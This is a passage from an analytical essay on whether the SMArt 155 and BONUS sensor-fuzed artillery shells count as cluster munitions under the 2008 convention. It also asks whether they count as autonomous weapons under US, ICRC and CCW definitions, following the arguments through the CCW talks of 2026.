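Britain answered that governments needed precise criteria, because otherwise each would decide for itself which of its weapons were legal. The ICRC supported the weight limit to stop manufacturers from getting round the limit on numbers, and thought it would help the treaty deal with future weapons.

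McGrath's criticism is too sweeping about numbers. If 5 per cent of submunitions fail, an older type of French artillery shell with 63 submunitions would leave about three duds on average, while BONUS would leave one for every ten shells fired. But the treaty limits the number of submunitions per shell, not the number of shells an army can fire. Twenty BONUS shells release 40 submunitions, as many as one CBU-105, and at the same failure rate both would leave two duds. Civilians benefit only if armies fire fewer submunitions overall, which is plausible for an expensive shell that attacks individual vehicles.

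The case for exactly four kilograms is weaker. A minimum weight excludes the small, cheap submunitions that did most of the damage, such as those in the French shell, which weigh 244 grams each. It also limits how many will fit in an artillery shell, since nine submunitions of just over four kilograms would take up most of the weight of a 155 mm round. A minimum of three kilograms would have done both almost as well, and the Skeet would have met it. The CBU-105 would still have carried too many submunitions, but a smaller American weapon using Skeets could have been legal.

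### Does the clause favour one technology?

Argentina and Spain complained that the clause rewarded a particular kind of weapon, and Slovakia objected to the requirement that the safety features be electronic. Both European countries had products at stake. Slovakia made a submunition with a mechanical self-destruct device, and Spain made a mortar bomb, the MAT-120, whose submunitions had electronic fuzes but did not search for targets.

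The complaint that the clause favours sensor-fuzed submunitions is accurate, and three of the countries that supported an exclusion, Germany, France and Sweden, were home to their manufacturers. But there was still a sound reason to treat these weapons differently. Self-destruct devices deal only with submunitions that fail, so an ordinary submunition with an excellent self-destruct device would still explode wherever it fell. A sensor-fuzed submunition is also meant to hold its fire when it finds no target.

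Australia defended the clause more broadly, arguing that armies would still have targets to attack after a weapon was banned, and that a very wide ban might lead them to use something worse. An army without SMArt or BONUS would probably attack the same vehicles with large numbers of ordinary explosive shells. This is a good argument for allowing the two shells where they replace a bombardment, but it does not apply where an army would otherwise not have fired.

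### What the treaty requires on duds and evidence

The clause requires two safety features but sets no maximum failure rate. Spain doubted that the features would be enough to prevent unacceptable harm, and Iraq, attending as an observer, pointed out that no weapon is completely reliable. SADARM's record of duds supports both objections.

On 22 May, Norway (2008) proposed stricter wording that defined self-destruction as leaving "no unexploded objects behind" and self-deactivation as making a dud safe to handle. The final text only requires a deactivated submunition to be inoperable, so it may still contain its full explosive charge.

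Bomb-disposal experts consulted by Jenzen-Jones nevertheless consider duds of this kind much safer than ordinary ones, and some who had handled unexploded CBU-105 submunitions called them "orders of magnitude safer". He adds that this also makes them easier for armed groups to collect. The Syrian group Jabhat al-Nusra released a video on the value of reusing submunitions, including Russian sensor-fuzed ones that had failed to explode.

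The CCM gives members ten years to clear unexploded submunitions from their territory, but only those from cluster munitions. Because SMArt and BONUS fall outside that definition, members have no duty under the CCM to clear unexploded submunitions from these shells, and people injured by them do not count as cluster munition victims. Other rules on explosive remnants of war may still apply.

Several governments wanted proof that the excluded weapons were safe for civilians. Austria objected to abstract criteria for weapons whose effects nobody yet knew, and asked that states report on new weapons and their actual effects. The ICRC also favoured reporting and a commitment to review the accuracy of excluded weapons. Canada replied that members could monitor developments at their regular meetings and amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority.

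The clause's most serious weakness is that the final text contains no duty to report on excluded weapons. Members can review the clause, but nobody has to supply the evidence they would need. According to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the first two review conferences adopted action plans in 2015 and 2021 for carrying out the treaty. Neither conference changed the treaty's definition of a cluster munition.

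The clause's opening words give its purpose as avoiding "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Borrie reports that some campaigners saw these words as a safeguard, arguing that a weapon meeting all five conditions could still be illegal if it caused these effects. This reading is possible but hard to defend, because the words give the reason for requiring the five features and do not add a sixth test, so a government that wanted to keep its shells could easily reject it.

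### A target object need not be a military one

The third condition requires each submunition to be designed to "detect and engage a single target object". The treaty does not define a target object or require the submunition to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, and the clause sets no recognition test or maximum rate of false detections. A submunition that fired at any warm object the size of a lorry could meet the condition if it attacked only one.

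Older cluster munitions harmed civilians partly because they scattered explosions over a wide area. The condition that each submunition must aim at a single object addresses that problem, but the submunition may still aim at the wrong object, such as a civilian lorry.

The general laws of war fill part of the gap by requiring commanders to direct attacks only at military objectives and to take constant care to spare civilians. The CCM repeats both rules in its preamble. Firing BONUS at a road where tanks and civilian lorries were mixed could therefore be unlawful even though the shell itself is legal. But a shell can fall outside the CCM's definition of a cluster munition without being able to distinguish civilians from soldiers, so the exclusion of SMArt and BONUS is not evidence that they can.

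### How governments and campaigners classify them today

SMArt and BONUS are best described as cluster munitions in the technical sense but not under the CCM. Jenzen-Jones writes that most specialists would class them as cluster munitions on their technical characteristics alone, since both release explosive submunitions. The difference between the definitions led to a legal dispute in Germany between Diehl and the journalist Stefan Aigner over whether he could call SMArt 155 a cluster munition. They settled in 2009, before the CCM had entered into force. The settlement does not show that either was wrong, since Diehl could point to the new treaty's definition and Aigner to the ordinary technical meaning.

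The treaty had 112 members in September 2026, according to the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion. Some important users of the shells, including the United States and Ukraine, have not joined, so the definition does not bind them.

Campaigners now appear to apply the legal definition too. Their annual survey, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, lists 18 countries that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, and Mines Action Canada reports that none of them belongs to the treaty. Germany, France and Sweden are all members, so they are not on the list, even though BONUS is still in production. The survey evidently does not count these shells as cluster munitions.

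## Are they autonomous weapons?

Under most current definitions, SMArt 155 and BONUS are autonomous weapons when a crew fires them at an area where it expects armoured vehicles. When the crew fires at a particular group of vehicles that someone has already identified, the US definition and the newest international text probably don't count them as autonomous weapons. The shell works the same way in both cases, so the classification depends on what the people firing it knew and decided beforehand.

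The label "autonomous weapon" has little legal effect so far. No treaty bans such weapons as a class, so BONUS can be autonomous and still be legal. Most governments that want new rules would prohibit some types and regulate the rest.

### Who selects the target?

Most definitions depend on the word "select". Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A submunition that scans a circle 200 metres across and fires at the first match seems to fit this description.

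But the directive has a second category, semi-autonomous weapons, for those meant to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It includes munitions that find their target after launch, provided that crews use them so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in the sensor's view. Artillery staff who aim BONUS at three tanks that a drone is watching probably meet that condition. If they aim at a wood where tanks may be hiding, they leave the submunition to select the tank.

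The word "operator" causes a further difficulty. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) quotes the directive's definition of an operator as a person who "operates a platform or weapon system". For a howitzer, that most naturally means the gun crew, who may receive only coordinates, while the commander who approved the attack knows far more about the target. On a narrow reading, the operator of a SMArt shell therefore never selects a tank.

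The ICRC adopted a broader definition in 2021. It covers weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", with sensors triggering the strike based on a general target profile. The definition fits SMArt and BONUS almost perfectly and has no exception for short searches.

France and Germany, which make these shells, used to set a much higher threshold in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. In 2016 France described lethal autonomous weapons as having no human supervision at all and able to move and adapt to their surroundings. Germany argued in 2018 that a weapon had to be able to learn and develop self-awareness to count as autonomous. Almost no existing weapon would have met those standards.

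Both governments have since changed their positions considerably. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting on 31 August 2026, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France now accepts that a weapon can be autonomous even if a person has set some of its targeting criteria in advance. That afternoon, Germany asked for a definition that was "broader rather than too narrow".

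### The CCW text of September 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its latest description of a lethal autonomous weapon system on 4 September 2026. According to the text quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, with loss of life as the result.

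The shells meet each part of this. A tank has a crew, so a successful attack is likely to kill someone. The submunition also identifies its target in the group's sense of the word. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari explains that the chair's background paper counted matching an object against a stored profile as a form of identification.

South Africa wanted the text to read "positively identify". That wording would have given less discriminating weapons a better chance of escaping the rules, because a submunition that confuses tanks with hot lorries arguably doesn't positively identify anything. The group didn't adopt the word.

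Other changes of wording matter less for these shells. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered a weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target". The group later added "identify", dropped it in May 2025 and restored it that December. SMArt and BONUS identify, select and engage targets after firing, so they fit every version. Replacing "and" with "or" would matter more for other weapons. A bill in the U.S. Congress covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, which might include a missile that only steers itself to a target chosen by its pilot.

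Whether the shells count as autonomous weapons depends on an exception that the expert group added in 2026. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had no such exception. The draft stated that a weapon could still be autonomous if a human set "the parameters of the target(s)", so it plainly covered both shells. The 2026 text excludes a system if the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

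Delegates disagreed about what a group was. The ICRC warned that governments could read the phrase to mean a whole class, such as tanks in general, and so exclude weapons that select which tank to attack. Pakistan pointed out that armies often define groups by their characteristics, so the exception would exempt most of the weapons the rule would otherwise cover. Ireland was concerned that a person's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates.

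Just before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put his interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group means one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". Under this interpretation, a system is still autonomous if the attackers choose only a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack.

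On this reading, the best-documented BONUS strikes would fall under the exception. French gunners in Iraq fired at a convoy, and the Ukrainian gunners in the RUSI account fired at a platoon of three tanks. Both targets were particular formations, even though the submunitions selected which vehicle to hit. A shot at a crossroads where tanks might pass would not qualify.

| Definition | Words that decide the result | Does it cover the shells? |
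|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | "select", "specific target groups" | Only if no operator has selected the target group |
| ICRC (2021) | "select and apply force" | Yes |
| France (2016) | No human supervision | Almost certainly not |
| Germany (2018) | Learning and self-awareness | No |
| GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) | "identify, select, and engage" | Yes |
| CCW expert group (September 2026) | "specific group of targets" | Yes, except against an identified formation |

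The exception fits poorly with the rest of the text. In den Bosch also recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. But whether the exception applies depends on what people did before a particular attack, so the same type of shell could be an autonomous weapon in one attack and not in another. That is workable for rules about use. Rules about testing or legal review apply before anyone knows how a crew will use the shell, so for those it is sensible to treat it as autonomous.

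Sari notes that the text describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", a looser phrase than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts. Under this wording, a drone that finds tanks and passes their position to the guns could become part of the weapon system, even if it was built for reconnaissance.

### How the shells appear in the debate

Participants in the CCW talks usually argue from general cases. The ICRC's example on 31 August was a weapon that picks one tank from the category of tanks. Pakistan's was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for an extended period, and Germany mentioned concerns about excluding "fire-and-forget" systems. These examples are directly relevant to SMArt and BONUS, but none of the three participants named either shell in its statement.

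Campaigners have also cited the wider class of weapons to which the shells belong. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a report for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Kayser (2021) acknowledges that weapons that detect and attack targets based on sensor readings "have been around for years". He uses them as a baseline and is concerned with newer weapons that search for longer, over larger areas and for more varied targets. Neither shell is among the ten systems he profiles.

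### "Such weapons have long been lawful"

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point to decades of use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) traces automatic air defence back to the Second World War and reports that at least 89 countries have it. The ship-defence gun Phalanx, for example, checks whether an object is approaching and how fast, and can then fire by itself. Some tanks carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for anyone to approve the shot. Defenders argue that if these systems are acceptable, letting a machine select a target cannot be wrong in itself.

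One reply is that air defence weapons mostly protect a ship, base or vehicle from something flying at it, and that their crews supervise them and can stop them. SMArt and BONUS attack crewed vehicles on land, often many kilometres away, and nobody can stop them after firing. The shells are therefore a much better example for the defenders than air defence.

Long acceptance of a weapon can also be a mistake. Anti-personnel landmines detonate when they sense a person, and they were lawful for most of the twentieth century before a majority of states banned them in 1997. Kayser notes that most early weapons with autonomous targeting operated in simpler surroundings, at sea or in the air, and that landmines were an exception and caused serious humanitarian problems.

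The argument still works against the view that all autonomous target selection should be illegal, but that view is less common than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. The ICRC, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, wants to ban systems that target people or have unpredictable effects and to restrict the others. A weapon's age is also poor evidence that it is safe for civilians. To judge its safety, governments would need to know how often its sensors select the wrong object, and the makers of SMArt and BONUS have never published that figure.

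### "The crew decides where and when"

A BONUS submunition spends less than four seconds looking for one general kind of object in an area that the artillery staff chose. Its users can therefore argue that people control the attack in every way that matters. Those people have closer control than an ordinary howitzer crew has when it fires dozens of explosive shells at the same spot, since most of those shells will hit something other than a tank.

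This fits the ICRC's approach to the law quite well. As Sari describes it, the ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack and expects users to be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. A commander with live video of the target can often meet this standard for a shell with a search area 200 metres across, but meeting it is close to impossible for a drone that roams for hours.

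The commander's judgement, however, has to hold from the moment of firing, not just during the search, and at long range the flight and descent can take a minute and a half. A lorry at 36 kilometres an hour covers 900 metres in that time, so one that was well outside the circle when the gun fired could be in the middle of it when the search begins. An ordinary shell has the same delay and nobody can recall it either, but it doesn't aim at the lorry.

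The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari's deeper objection is that this duty applies to the specific object they are about to hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't show that the object under the sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". If the weapon chooses the object, nobody can finish verifying it beforehand, so the sensors have to do part of the verification.

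Sari does not conclude that such weapons are unlawful. In his view, a weapon can comply with the law by handing the decision back to a person, making the assessment itself, or holding its fire when the situation is beyond its abilities. SMArt and BONUS can do the last only crudely. They destroy themselves if they find no matching target, but they cannot detect that a matching tank is parked beside a bus full of people.

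So the argument is strong when someone is watching the target and knows what else is nearby, but weak when the crew fires based on an old report. In that case, people choose where to attack, but heat readings and a measurement of height and outline determine what the weapon hits.

### "A four-second search is nothing like a two-hour one"

People who want strict rules can accept these shells and still object to weapons that search for hours, hunt people or recognise targets through machine learning. The Mini Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, shows how large the gap can be. Kayser gives its published specifications:

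| | BONUS Mk II | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Search of under 4 seconds | Up to 120 minutes in the air |
| Area | 32,000 square metres | Range of 100 kilometres |
| Targets | Armoured vehicles | Radars and other sources of radio emissions |
| Calling off the attack | Impossible after firing | Operator can stop it until the last moment |

The drone can fly for about 1,800 times as long as BONUS searches. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres is roughly a million times the size of BONUS's search area, though the drone could search only part of it in one flight. A commander cannot know what will be in an area that large two hours later.

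The other two rows favour the Mini Harpy. Few civilian objects emit military radar signals, so the drone's target profile may be harder to match by accident than one based on heat and shape. In its normal mode, an operator watches a video feed and approves the strike. The manufacturer also mentions a "fully autonomous" option, which Kayser thinks most likely means that the drone attacks without approval.

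BONUS does not let its operator abort an attack. That ability is worth having, although it does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to SIPRI, the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew misread the information under stress.

Learned target recognition adds a different uncertainty. Sari describes the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, which learns before a strike what types of target look like and then compares its camera's view with what it has learned. Engineers can write down the height and width limits in a laser-based profile, but it is much harder to list everything that a learned model might classify as a tank.

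The best reply to this third argument is that there is no natural place to draw the line. Kayser expects gradual steps towards more autonomy, with no single turning point. If four seconds is acceptable, a manufacturer can ask about forty, and then about ten minutes. That is a good reason to write limits on time and area into the rules, but not to treat a shell and a two-hour drone as the same thing.

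### How autonomy changed from a defence to a concern

In 2006 Germany cited "autonomous target detection" as a reason to exclude shells like SMArt from the definition of cluster munitions. In the CCW talks of the 2020s, a weapon comes under discussion because it has this same capability.

Both views can be right because they compare the shells with different alternatives. In 2006 the alternative was a submunition that exploded wherever it landed, so a sensor that made it fire only when it detected a tank was an obvious improvement. In the present talks the alternative is a person who looks at the tank and decides to attack it, and the sensor removes that judgement.

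Germany doesn't seem worried that the debate on autonomous weapons will force it to give up the shell it protected in the earlier debate. On 31 August 2026 it joined a statement, read out by Brazil, that backed the group's June draft as a basis for negotiations. France and Sweden, which make BONUS, also joined, as did Finland, Greece, Norway and Switzerland, which have bought one shell or the other. These countries presumably expect to be able to keep using their shells under any new rules.

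The drafts suggest that they are right. Under the December 2025 version, states should limit an autonomous weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. A submunition that searches one small circle for a few seconds and fires once fits all four limits well. The version also says that users should be able to deactivate weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons should include a self-destruct or similar mechanism. The shells meet this provision only because the "or" allows a self-destruct mechanism alone.

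The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions that would probably not prohibit the shells either. One would ban systems that target people, but the shells' target profiles describe vehicles. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC's examples include tanks. This second rule would be harder to meet if it required proof that the shells' sensors reject civilian lorries. A requirement in the 2026 draft that weapons be traceable could also be hard to meet, because a submunition destroys its own electronics when it fires.

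### What the CCW decided in November 2026

The expert group sent its text to the CCW's review conference in Geneva. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate was already disappointed, complaining that a few countries had forced late changes and the group had deleted important paragraphs.

The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they will be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), judged that the effort had "run aground". That is a little harsh, since governments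 now have a deadline and an agreed description to work from, but the decision does not yet restrict any weapon.

If the September text is adopted unchanged, it will cover SMArt and BONUS whenever a crew fires them without a particular formation in mind. The text may well change, because it expressly allows governments to include or exclude types of system later. A country that owns the shells could ask for an exemption by name or by design, as several did in Dublin. It would then have to explain why the shells, which choose their own targets, should be exempt from rules written for such weapons. Its best argument would be that they search a small area for a short time.
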